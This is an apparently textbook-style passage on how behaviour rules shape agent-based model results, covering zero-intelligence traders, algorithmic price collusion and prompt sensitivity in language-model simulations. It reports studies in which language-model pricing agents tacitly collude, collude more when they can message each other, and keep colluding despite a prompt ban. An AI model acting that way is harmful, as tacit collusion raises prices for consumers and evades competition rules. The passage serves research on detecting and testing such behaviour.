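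The calculation depends on nobody trading at a loss. Gode and Sunder treated this as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market stops a buyer from arriving with more money than the good is worth to them. In their view, the constraint is a behaviour rule, because it makes traders reject any deal that would leave them worse off. Without the constraint, the random traders did not reach efficient outcomes. This is a good objection to crediting the institution alone, but the result still shows that a market can be efficient when its traders reason very little.

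Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices converge to the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. They called the earlier result an artefact of the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen. For example, suppose that every buyer values the good at 100, every seller has a cost of 20, and there are more sellers than buyers. The equilibrium price is 20, because sellers without a buyer would undercut any higher price. Random traders never trade below 20 but often trade well above it, so their average price is above equilibrium. Efficiency still reaches 100% once every buyer has bought, so the traders' reasoning in this market affects the price but not efficiency.

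Cliff and Bruten added a simple form of learning to the random traders and obtained prices much closer to those in experiments with people. Gjerstad and Shachat report a similar difference in how much prices vary within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for simulated traders who used past offers to estimate whether a new one would succeed. Random and learning traders are therefore easy to tell apart by the spread of prices, even though their efficiency is similar.

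Brewer and colleagues tested the difference with an intervention. In an ordinary double auction, the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade early and leave, which pushes later prices towards equilibrium even if everyone bids at random. The researchers removed this effect by passing each used value or cost to another trader, so that supply and demand never shrank. Prices among random traders should then stay as scattered as at the start, and they did in simulations of about 1.5 million trades for each of six sets of values and costs. In three experiments with 16 students each, prices generally settled down. In one trading interval, their variance fell from 85.5 over the first 100 trades to 6.5 over the last 93. The students must have been doing something that the random traders were not, but the experiment does not show what.

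Other studies support the narrower claim that institutions sometimes matter more than strategies. In *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, Farmer and colleagues (2003) compared a model of random orders with data from the London Stock Exchange. They concluded that the way the market forms prices influenced its statistical properties more than the traders' strategic behaviour did. In *Importance of Being Intelligent*, Sunder (2022) writes that some important market outcomes are robust to the traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it. A modeller therefore has to show for each output that the choice of behaviour rule doesn't matter.

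### Explaining actual events

A claim about why something happened is harder to defend when several rules would have produced it. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff made this argument about Artificial Anasazi in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2009). To explain fully why the valley's population rose and fell, a model has to describe what the households really did. Researchers often cannot check this, because they cannot survey or run experiments on households that left around 1300. Grüne-Yanoff allowed that the model may still help people understand the valley. He thought it does so by offering a possible functional analysis, which shows how a system's parts could together give it some capacity, rather than a possible causal history of the event.

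One reply is that a model can narrow the possible explanations without proving any of them. For example, rules based on subsistence alone did not empty the simulated valley, which counted against the idea that hunger was the only reason people left. In *Explanation in Agent-Based Modelling* (2012), Corinna Elsenbroich also defended agent-based models against Grüne-Yanoff's criticism, arguing that they can be used to investigate the mechanisms behind social phenomena.

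The reply works best when there are only a few serious candidates. Ruling out two rules may be a real advance if specialists defend only three, but it achieves little if the number of possible rules is unlimited. Even with few candidates, Epstein's caution about auxiliary conditions applies. Grüne-Yanoff's argument seems right for the Anasazi households' choice of farms, where many rules fit the population record and direct evidence of the decisions is gone. It is weaker for trout or market traders, because researchers can still observe them and test their behavior.

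### Acting when rivals remain

Modellers often have to advise on a decision before anyone can choose between the rival rules. Reporting the range of predicted effects is then better than reporting the best-fitting model's prediction. In the fishery, if no landing records exist and g could be anywhere from 1 to 3, the predicted effect of halving the catch ranges from a 10% decline to 90% growth each round. As before, this range is not a confidence interval.

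The modeller can then look for an action that works under every remaining rule. The cut in the catch needed to stop the decline ranges from 9% when g is 3 to 100% when g is 1, so only a complete closure is sure to work. If a permanent closure is too costly, the government could choose a policy whose worst outcome is tolerable, or one that it can reverse.

Closing the fishery for one round would also be a good experiment, because the stock would then grow by the factor g alone. A stock of 33 would rise to between 33 and 99, a much wider range than the survey's margin of error. If the next survey found 66 fish, g would be about 2, and catching half the stock each round would hold it steady. The government could then reopen the fishery with a limit somewhat below half the stock, to allow for survey error.

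## Testing predicted collusion among pricing and trading algorithms

Many sellers now let software set their prices. Some economists have predicted that programs told only to maximise profit will learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Competition law would be hard to apply to this, because it usually targets explicit agreements. The prediction comes mainly from agent-based models in which a few simulated firms learn by trial and error. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly replaced the learning rule in these models to see whether the high prices remain.

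### How Q-learning works

Most of the models use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each state s it can observe and a column for each action a it can take. In a pricing model, the state might be the prices both firms charged in the last round, and the action is the program's next price. Each cell holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit from charging a in state s and pricing as well as possible afterwards. After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

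Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all prices a′ available in that state. The discount factor δ is the weight on profit one round later, and the learning rate α sets how far new information moves the old estimate. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the firm earns 0.3 and the best estimate in the new state is 5.2, the new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04, and every other cell stays the same.

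The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it explores by picking a price at random. Without exploration it might never learn about prices that looked poor early on. A single program in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best policy if it explores enough. Two programs learning at once have no such guarantee, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

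### High prices and punished price cuts

In the best-known experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that sold similar products and set prices simultaneously. Each firm's cost was 1 per unit. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price, was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, was about 1.92. The programs chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program stored only the previous round's prices, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 cells.

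The exploration rate fell over time as ε = e^(−βt). Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of the learning rate α with 100 values of β, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. They stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. To measure the outcome, they used the profit gain

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit per firm at the end, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. It averaged between 70% and 90% across the entire grid of α and β.

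Economists call high prices collusion only if a reward and punishment scheme makes undercutting unprofitable. In this market, each firm earns about 0.34 per round at the monopoly price and 0.22 at the competitive price. If its rival charges the monopoly price, a firm earns the most, 0.41, by charging about 1.66. It gains 0.07 for one round but would lose 0.11 in a single round of competitive pricing afterwards, so even a brief punishment makes undercutting unprofitable.

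To look for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues took programs that had finished learning and forced one of them to cut its price for one round. The rival responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average. In about half the sessions at the study's main parameter setting, each program was also playing a best response to the other along the path the two actually followed.

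Punishment requires memory and some concern for the future. Without memory, the programs earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Lowering the discount factor δ to 0.35 reduced the profit gain from over 80% to 16%, though it rose a little when δ fell further. Calvano and colleagues attribute that rise to the update formula, in which δ also affects how fast the programs learn. This also makes the fall harder to interpret, because lowering δ both weakens any threat of punishment and changes the learning.

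Calvano and colleagues changed many features of the market. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It was 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, and just under 60% when a competitor entered and left at random. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, it was 70%. They acknowledge that they made these changes separately, so combinations might matter more. All the firms still used Q-learning.

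### Learning from prices the firm did not charge

Standard Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price it charged, so it cannot infer anything about sales at $8 from selling out at $7, as a shopkeeper could. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compared this "asynchronous" learning with "synchronous" learning, in which the program also calculates what it would have earned at every other price, given the rival's price.

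In the basic model, two firms sell identical goods that cost them 2 per unit. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 10. Each firm's program chooses from 100 possible prices and ignores future profits, so threats cannot deter it. The median price over 100 runs quickly fell to the competitive level, just above cost, when the programs learned synchronously, but stayed far above cost when they learned asynchronously.

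A pricing program can keep charging a high price because it underestimates the profit from a lower one. Suppose both firms charge 8 and split the sale, earning 3 each. A firm that cut its price to 7.9 would take the whole sale and earn 5.9. But if its program last tried 7.9 when the rival was charging less, it sold nothing and may have stored a low estimate for that price. It then keeps charging 8 and never corrects the estimate. A synchronous program calculates the profit of 5.9 without having to try 7.9, so it undercuts.

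Perfect counterfactuals require detailed information about demand, which a real program may not have. Asker and colleagues therefore also tested a program given only the information that demand falls as the price rises, and this removed much of the price increase. Random exploration worked less well and took more computation. With five firms, even the asynchronous programs showed little tendency to settle above competitive prices.

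When the programs valued future profits and remembered past prices, synchronous learning also raised prices above the competitive level, though significantly less than asynchronous learning did. Asker and colleagues attribute part of this increase to threats of lower future profits. Those threats can't account for all of it, because much of the increase also appeared when the programs had no memory.

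In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai found that sellers running price experiments can end up with prices above the competitive level even if they ignore competitors' prices. This happened when the experiments were informative, probably because the firms' experiments become correlated. If both firms tend to raise prices together, each loses few customers and concludes that demand is less sensitive to its own price than it really is. Long-run prices were competitive when random variation in sales made the experiments uninformative.

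### Exploration, time and better algorithms

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, argue that Q-learning programs can appear to collude because they stop exploring too soon. In their first example, two programs repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with no memory, so neither can punish the other for defecting. Abada and colleagues showed that both programs can get stuck cooperating if exploration fades too quickly, but learn to defect with constant exploration and unlimited time.

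For example, suppose each program earns 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect, and 4 when it defects against a cooperator. Both now cooperate, and each has a stored value of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, the latter from a period when both defected. If one program tries defecting, it earns 4, but with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on the future, its estimate for defecting rises only from 1 to 1.3. If its partner keeps cooperating, it must try defecting 11 times before that estimate exceeds the value for cooperating. If exploration ends after five tries, both cooperate permanently without either having threatened the other.

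Abada and colleagues then simulated firms that choose quantities and remember one round, ending with exploration rates of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. More thorough exploration reduced cooperation. This seems to conflict with Asker and colleagues' finding that exploration helped only a little, but they tested a different market and stopped exploration after twice the time the basic program needed to settle. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (a 2024 study of other learning rules) also cites evidence that enough exploration removes the effect in price-setting markets. The result therefore depends partly on how much exploration the modeller allows.

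Abada and colleagues also replaced Q-learning with three other learning methods, including a more sophisticated one based on two neural networks, and the apparent collusion disappeared. This contradicts the common assumption that more sophisticated algorithms will collude more easily, at least for the algorithms and market they tested. The neural-network method also consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed, so a firm would have a reason to switch to it.

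Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, questioned whether the original experiment represents independent firms. Both firms use the same algorithm, parameters and list of prices, and start at the same moment. The version published in *Management Science* concludes that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement, especially since the first alternative pricing rule outperformed Q-learning.

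They also argue that the programs take too long to learn to collude for it to matter to the firm's objective. In the middle of Calvano and colleagues' parameter grid, learning took about 850,000 rounds, which is 97 years if firms change prices hourly, or about 19 months if they change them every minute. With δ at 0.95 per round, profit 100 rounds ahead has a weight of 0.6%, so profits after 850,000 rounds are worth practically nothing at the start.

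Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete and that firms could train their programs offline before using them. When they matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but the programs recovered much of it in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Even a tenth of that time would be long in a market where prices change hourly, but it might be only days in markets with much faster trading.

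### Threats or faulty learning

This is a case of equifinality, because learned threats and faulty learning can both produce high prices. Calvano and colleagues later called the results of these mechanisms "genuine" and "spurious" collusion. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises the distinction, spurious collusion occurs when algorithms simply fail to find the price cut that would pay. The mechanisms predict different responses to several tests:

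| Test | Learned threats | Faulty learning |
|---|---|---|
| Force one firm to cut its price | The rival retaliates and the cut loses money | The rival need not retaliate, and the cut can pay |
| Let one firm calculate its best plan against the other | It keeps the high price | It undercuts and earns more |
| Remove the firms' memory of past prices | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Let the programs evaluate prices they did not charge | High prices can survive | Prices fall |

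Calvano and colleagues classify their result as genuine collusion because the programs respond to forced price cuts and charge less when they place less weight on future profits. They also argue that the response is not purely mechanical, because after a very small forced cut, both firms drop their prices well below the forced price before recovering. This pattern makes sense as punishment but would be odd for a system that merely drifts back to its resting point.

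Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this interpretation on 1,024 trained pairs whose strategies they froze. They first reproduced the earlier results. The average price was 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. If both firms charge that price, the profit gain is about 86%. A forced price cut led the rival to cut its price in 1,013 pairs and was unprofitable in 92% of them.

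They then forced one firm to raise its price. The rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found price wars after increases as well as cuts. Incomplete learning is a simpler explanation than a threat to punish any departure from the agreed price, although such a threat is possible in principle. During learning, the programs visit most combinations of prices too rarely to evaluate them well, and the prices they set in response to these combinations are fairly low on average. Any price change, up or down, large or small, therefore tends to trigger a low price. This would also explain the large response to small cuts.

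In 89% of the pairs, every combination of prices eventually led back to the same long-run prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the recovery after a price cut doesn't identify a punishment scheme, because the pair would return after any disturbance. This is right, but the recovery doesn't rule out punishment either. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that in a simpler market, the most successful Q-learning programs learned "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If one firm undercuts, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price. Every combination leads back to high prices, yet undercutting once or constantly wouldn't pay, given the profits in Calvano and colleagues' market and a choice of only the competitive and monopoly prices.

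The more informative test is whether any plan would earn a firm more than its learned strategy does against the rival's frozen strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan and found that it would raise a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only one pair had both programs playing best responses. The forced-cut test had missed these opportunities because it returned the deviating firm to its learned strategy after one round, so that firm joined the price war too. A firm that plans ahead can choose its later prices to exploit the rival's reactions.

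This is difficult to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding of best responses in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one price change at a time, but they present this as their reading of the procedure. Their main programs also trained for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts, instead of until their strategies settled. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to settle the disagreement, so a larger sample trained in the original way would be valuable.

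Studies also disagree about the effect of the number of possible prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that with 100 prices, the average price was only 24% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This corresponds to a profit gain of about 37%, compared with Calvano and colleagues' 70%. But a table for 100 prices has a million cells, so two million rounds allow an average of two visits to each. The low average price may therefore reflect too little time to learn rather than the larger number of prices.

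The programs may deter simple deviations even if they do not deter the most profitable one. A competitor that tries a one-round discount and watches the result would usually lose money and give up. The evidence against the original explanation is therefore strongest for a competitor that can study the program and plan against it.

High prices can arise without threats or mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that this can happen when one firm uses a standard learning algorithm and the other chooses a good pricing policy that doesn't respond to its rival. A modeller who rules out threats as the cause of high prices has therefore not yet shown that better algorithms would lower them.

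### Trading algorithms

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found both threats and faulty learning in a single model. Their Q-learning traders compete to profit from what they know about an asset's true value. Large orders reveal this information and move the price, which reduces everyone's profit per share. The traders can therefore earn more together if they all trade cautiously, but each would gain by trading more aggressively while the others held back.

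Other investors trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, which adds noise to the price. When there was little noise and prices did not adjust too closely to the asset's value, the traders learned to use the price to detect aggressive trading and respond to it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this collusion through "artificial intelligence". When there was a lot of noise, the price was a poor signal of what other traders had done, but profits were still above the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji attribute these profits to a learning bias the traders shared, which they call "artificial stupidity".

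The bias arises because the programs correct overestimates more reliably than underestimates. A program that overestimates an action's value will repeat it and correct the estimate, but one that underestimates it may abandon the action and never correct the estimate. This affects aggressive trading more, because doubling an order also doubles the gain or loss from a random price movement. After enough bad luck, all the programs may settle on small orders.

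A modeller who varied only the amount of noise and measured profit might see collusion throughout the range and call it robust, even though its cause had changed within that range. It would be better to record, as a separate output, how other traders respond to a forced aggressive order. A regulator would also need to know which mechanism caused the collusion, because making trades harder to observe could weaken the threats but would not correct the learning bias.

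### Language models that set prices

Unlike Q-learning programs, language-model agents don't need a long period of trial and error in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer placed pairs of agents based on GPT-4 in a market like Calvano and colleagues' for 300 rounds. Each agent received the recent history of prices and profits, wrote down its plans, and chose its next price. Its instructions were to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

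Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer compared two versions of the prompt. Both told the agents to explore different pricing strategies, but one added that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Agents given this addition set lower prices, while those without it came close to the monopoly price. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts. The written plans of the agents that set higher prices also showed more concern about starting a price war.

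The wording of the prompt is therefore part of the behaviour rule, and a firm could unknowingly raise prices through its choice of words. The agents' written concern about price wars suggests that they avoid undercutting because they expect retaliation, but that expectation may be wrong. To check this, a modeller could save the history of a market, replace one price with a lower one, and continue the simulation from there many times with and without the change. This would show how the rival responds on average and whether the cut raises the agent's profit.

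Later experiments used different markets and agents. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues had language-model sellers make offers in a market with repeated trading. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and the amount of collusion also depended on the model and on pressure or oversight from simulated authorities. The effect of messages is relevant to a different prediction from the one that sellers will collude without communicating.

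Mixed populations are particularly important because firms in a real market will probably not all use the same agent with the same instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Jussi Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that giving agents different degrees of patience or different access to data cut the excess over competitive prices by more than half. Adding more competitors also undermined collusion, as did pairing a language model with a Q-learning program. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not undermine it, because one tended to lead and the other to follow.

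*Institutional AI* (2026) tested whether forbidding collusion in the prompt would reduce it among language-model firms that choose how much to produce, and found no reliable improvement. External rules that detected and penalised collusion worked much better. The prediction of collusion in that market therefore held even when the prompt forbade it, although Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had found that a mild reminder about sales was enough to lower prices. The reminder may have had more effect because it gives an agent a reason to undercut, which a ban does not.

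### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study is of German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues had no record of which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. Profit margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

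This pattern fits the prediction that interacting algorithms raise prices. It is hard to explain if the software only helps each station judge demand, because a station without competitors should benefit from that too. But threats and faulty learning would both raise margins when two stations adopt the software, and the researchers could not see what it did. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that no evidence shows Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

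Pricing software can also raise prices without learning anything. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) found that some online retailers of allergy medicines changed their prices much more often than others, and that these faster retailers tended to charge less. In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow retailer knows that a fast one will quickly undercut its price, so it gains less from setting a low one, and both charge more than they would if they set prices simultaneously. An investigator who finds high prices in such a market should therefore check how often each firm reprices before concluding that the algorithms have learned to collude.

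### What survives a change of rule

Algorithms can reach high prices without instructions or communication under many different rules, including several versions of Q-learning, programs that ignore their rivals, and some language-model agents. But learning algorithms do not generally do so. Short-sighted programs that evaluate every price compete, as do some more sophisticated learners, and the outcome can also depend heavily on the number of firms and the differences between them.

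The least certain part of the prediction is that algorithms keep prices high by punishing competitors for price cuts. Q-learning programs respond to price cuts in a way that makes simple undercutting unprofitable, but a competitor able to plan against them could often profit. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's trading simulations, the cause of collusion can change with market conditions even when the learning rule stays the same. A regulator therefore can't assume that an algorithm's high prices depend on the threat of punishment, or that a more capable replacement would compete.

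## Measuring sensitivity when the agents are language models

The behaviour rule of a language-model agent consists of a text prompt and the large language model that responds to it. When this replaces a coded rule, the simulation's inputs also include the prompt's wording and layout, the form in which an agent sees its earlier rounds, the model itself, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A configuration is one complete choice of these inputs, together with the network and the other usual settings.

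Like the choice between coded rules, most of these inputs have no natural range. An instruction to fish sustainably can be paraphrased endlessly, and there is no agreed point at which a paraphrase becomes a different instruction. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of whether simulated rivals go to war, acknowledges that nobody can define the population of possible prompts and sample from it. The study instead checks that its results hold within each model and when any one model is dropped from the pooled data. This tests the choice of models well, but it doesn't test the wording of the prompts.

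### One persona in three layouts

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing. The prompt gave both agents the same persona, a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and stays competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as prose, as a bullet list and as a two-column table, and ran each version 30 times with each of four models.

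Agents based on GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona, 23.0% with the bullet list and about 97% with the table. The difference between the prose persona and the bullet list was 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62 to 88).

The most informative comparison is between the list and the table. Their wording is nearly the same, so most of the 74-point gap between them must come from layout. Both differ from the prose in wording as well as layout, because they turn its phrase "while staying competitive" into a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive, which might encourage defection.

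The program also counted any reply it could not interpret after one retry as a defection. A layout that caused more of these replies would therefore make agents appear less cooperative. Anyone who repeats the experiment should report how often this happened under each layout.

### How interaction changes the effect

Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. For these games they averaged the size of the effect over the four opponents, ignoring its direction. Here are the effects of changing the layout, in percentage points of cooperation:

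| Change of layout | Opponent | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to list | Fixed strategies | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Prose to list | Same model | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
| Prose to table | Fixed strategies | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Prose to table | Same model | 1.2 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

For three of the models, interaction between two agents amplified the effect of changing the persona from prose to a list, but for DeepSeek it damped the effect. Retaliation can explain amplification. For example, an agent might defect unprovoked in 1% of rounds under one layout and 10% under the other. Against an opponent that always cooperates, its cooperation falls from 99% to 90%. If two such agents play each other, and both defect for the rest of the game once either has defected, cooperation over ten rounds falls from 91%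 to 42%.

The change from prose to a table produced a different pattern. Interaction almost eliminated the effect for GPT-5.2 and reduced it for Claude, but still amplified it for Gemini. A modeller who tested the GPT-5.2 agent only against copies of itself would conclude that the prose and the table were interchangeable, and could be badly wrong about how the agent treats other opponents. Modellers therefore cannot safely infer a population's sensitivity from tests on single agents, or a single agent's sensitivity from tests on a population.

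The comparison is flawed because the prompts for the two kinds of game also differed. One described the opponent as following an unknown fixed policy, and the other as a model-driven player with the same prompt framing. An agent may cooperate simply because it expects its opponent to reason as it does. To isolate the effect of interaction, the modeller would have to give agents the same description of the opponent in both kinds of game.

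Ye and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the game. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 19.3 percentage points more when the prompt described the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person than when it used standard game-theory labels. Since cooperation cannot exceed 100%, their cooperation rate under the standard labels must have been below 81%, but agents with the same prose persona cooperated in 98.2% of rounds in the layout experiment. Ye and colleagues worded the rules slightly differently in the two experiments, which may account for the gap of at least 17 points.

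How agents saw the game's history (as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics) mattered less. The largest difference was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, which was statistically significant, and 13.8 points for Gemini, which was not, presumably because Gemini's runs varied more. Someone looking only at the significance tests would think Gemini was the less sensitive of the two.

### Layout in a simulated social network

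In their other experiment, Ye and colleagues ran 100 agents on a social network for 15 rounds. Each agent held a fixed opinion on regulating AI and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. An echo chamber forms if agents interact mainly with others who share their opinion. Ye and colleagues measured this by assortativity, which is positive when like-minded agents interact more than they would by chance and negative when they interact less.

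When each agent's profile was written as prose instead of a bullet list, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time. But they replied to or reposted agents with different opinions 5.15 percentage points more often, and assortativity was 0.194 lower by the end. The effect on assortativity was much smaller for Gemini (0.035) and not statistically significant for Claude or DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek agents shifted their activity in the opposite direction from GPT-5.2 agents, directing 7.35 percentage points less of it at agents with different opinions.

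When the layout changed, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same target in only 55.1% of matched decisions. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts a decision with no target in either run as a disagreement. Also, once two runs diverge by chance, agents see different posts and can't choose the same ones. Repeating the bullet-list runs with the same settings would show how much agreement to expect when the layout doesn't change.

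Changes to the simulated system also affected assortativity. Raising each agent's chance of being active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 increased it in all four models, by 0.068 to 0.108. Letting agents remember four rounds instead of two increased it in every model except GPT-5.2.

### Auditing a claim

Ye and colleagues used these experiments to develop a list of what to vary. Five items concern how the prompt presents the simulation while the simulation itself stays fixed: the prompt's format, the order and placement of instructions, the wording, the encoding of past events, and the order in which interactions appear. Eight concern the simulation itself: the model, the agents' characteristics, their reasoning, their memory, the rules of interaction, any intervention, the environment, and the size and make-up of the population. They had proposed this kind of audit earlier the same year in *Stop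 Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026).

The modeller states the claim and what would count as preserving it, such as the direction of an effect or its size within a tolerance. For each input, the modeller then decides whether it has a counterpart in the real situation. How a choice is framed affects people too, so framing has one. A bullet list in an agent's persona does not. After registering the changes to test, the modeller runs them and reaches one of four verdicts:

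- Robust: the claim holds under every change tested, and the tests are broad and precise enough.
- Scope-limited: the claim holds only under some of the realistic conditions.
- Implementation-sensitive: a change with no real counterpart substantially alters the conclusion.
- Inconclusive: the tests are too few or too imprecise.

Whether GPT-5.2 agents cooperated stably depended on how the simulation was implemented. The results were inconclusive on whether the agents form echo chambers, because nobody had specified how much assortativity counts as an echo chamber.

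The verdict can depend heavily on which inputs the modeller thinks have real counterparts. Ye and colleagues treated an agent's chance of being active as having no real counterpart for the echo-chamber claim. But people on real platforms differ in how often they post, and a modeller who classified this input as realistic could change the verdict from implementation-sensitive to scope-limited. Ye and colleagues also changed one input at a time around a default configuration, which leaves most interactions between inputs untested.

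### When a study finds no effect

If a study had few runs, its failure to detect an effect is weak evidence that a prompt is harmless. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) simulated an epidemic among 100 agents based on a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each day the model received an agent's personality, its health and the share of the town newly infected, and decided whether the agent should stay at home. An agent that went out met five others.

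Changing "knows about the virus" to "learns about the virus" reduced the share of agents going out by about 10 percentage points at a given level of infection. Telling agents that they already had enough savings raised the share by about 9 points, although Williams and Hosseinichimeh had expected it to fall. Neither replacing "knows about" with "is aware of" nor changing the agents' names had a statistically significant effect, so Williams and Hosseinichimeh concluded that the simulation is insensitive to synonymous wording and to names.

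Each version had only five runs. Suppose the average share of agents going out varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The 95% interval for a difference between two versions would then extend about 7 points either side of the estimate. The estimated effect of "is aware of" was −1.5 points, so its interval would run from roughly −9 to +6 and include an effect almost as large as that of "learns". If the estimated difference were zero, it would take about 48 runs of each version to show that the true difference is within 2 points of zero.

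Williams and Hosseinichimeh's regressions appear to have more data because they treat every day as a separate observation, with between 316 and 383 in each comparison. But days in the same run belong to the same epidemic. With m days per run and a correlation of ρ between them, n observations are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 383 observations come from ten runs and ρ is 0.2, they are worth about 46. The significant results may therefore also be less certain than they look. Williams and Hosseinichimeh acknowledge that they tested only one close pair of synonyms and that the results may apply only to that version of ChatGPT. Going out did become less common as infections rose under every prompt, so that broad pattern has better support.

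A study can also miss an effect because the output barely depends on what changed. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) used a language model for one of about 320 agents in Schelling's segregation model. The ordinary agents compared group labels. The language-model agent received a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and had to count how many neighbours shared its liking for blue or red. The usual rule then determined whether it moved.

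Blando and colleagues found no detectable change in the share of contented agents over 60 steps, using 20 simulations of each version. But one agent in 320 can directly change that share by only 0.3 percentage points, while their confidence intervals could be up to 10 points wide. Even an agent that miscounted every time would probably have gone unnoticed. An agent that counts correctly follows Schelling's own rule, so it should cause no change.

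Their preliminary checks are more useful. Before running the simulation, they tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on the counting task alone. The two smallest miscounted or stopped responding on some tests, while the two larger ones passed them all. Without such a check, a modeller might attribute a collective result to the behaviour rule when the agents could not follow it.

The running times of the full simulations also show why Blando and colleagues used only one language-model agent. The simulations took about 2 seconds without it and 8,917 seconds with it. If all 320 agents had consulted the model at the same speed, one call after another, the simulations would have taken about 33 days.

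### The collapse of shared resources

The GovSim simulation produced the best-known prediction of collective failure among language-model agents. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents share a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately chose their catches, then saw what everyone had taken and could talk. The remaining fish doubled, up to the maximum, but if fewer than 5 tons remained, the stock collapsed permanently. The agents could sustain a catch of 10 tons each a month. Two other versions used the same arithmetic for shepherds sharing a pasture and factories sharing a river.

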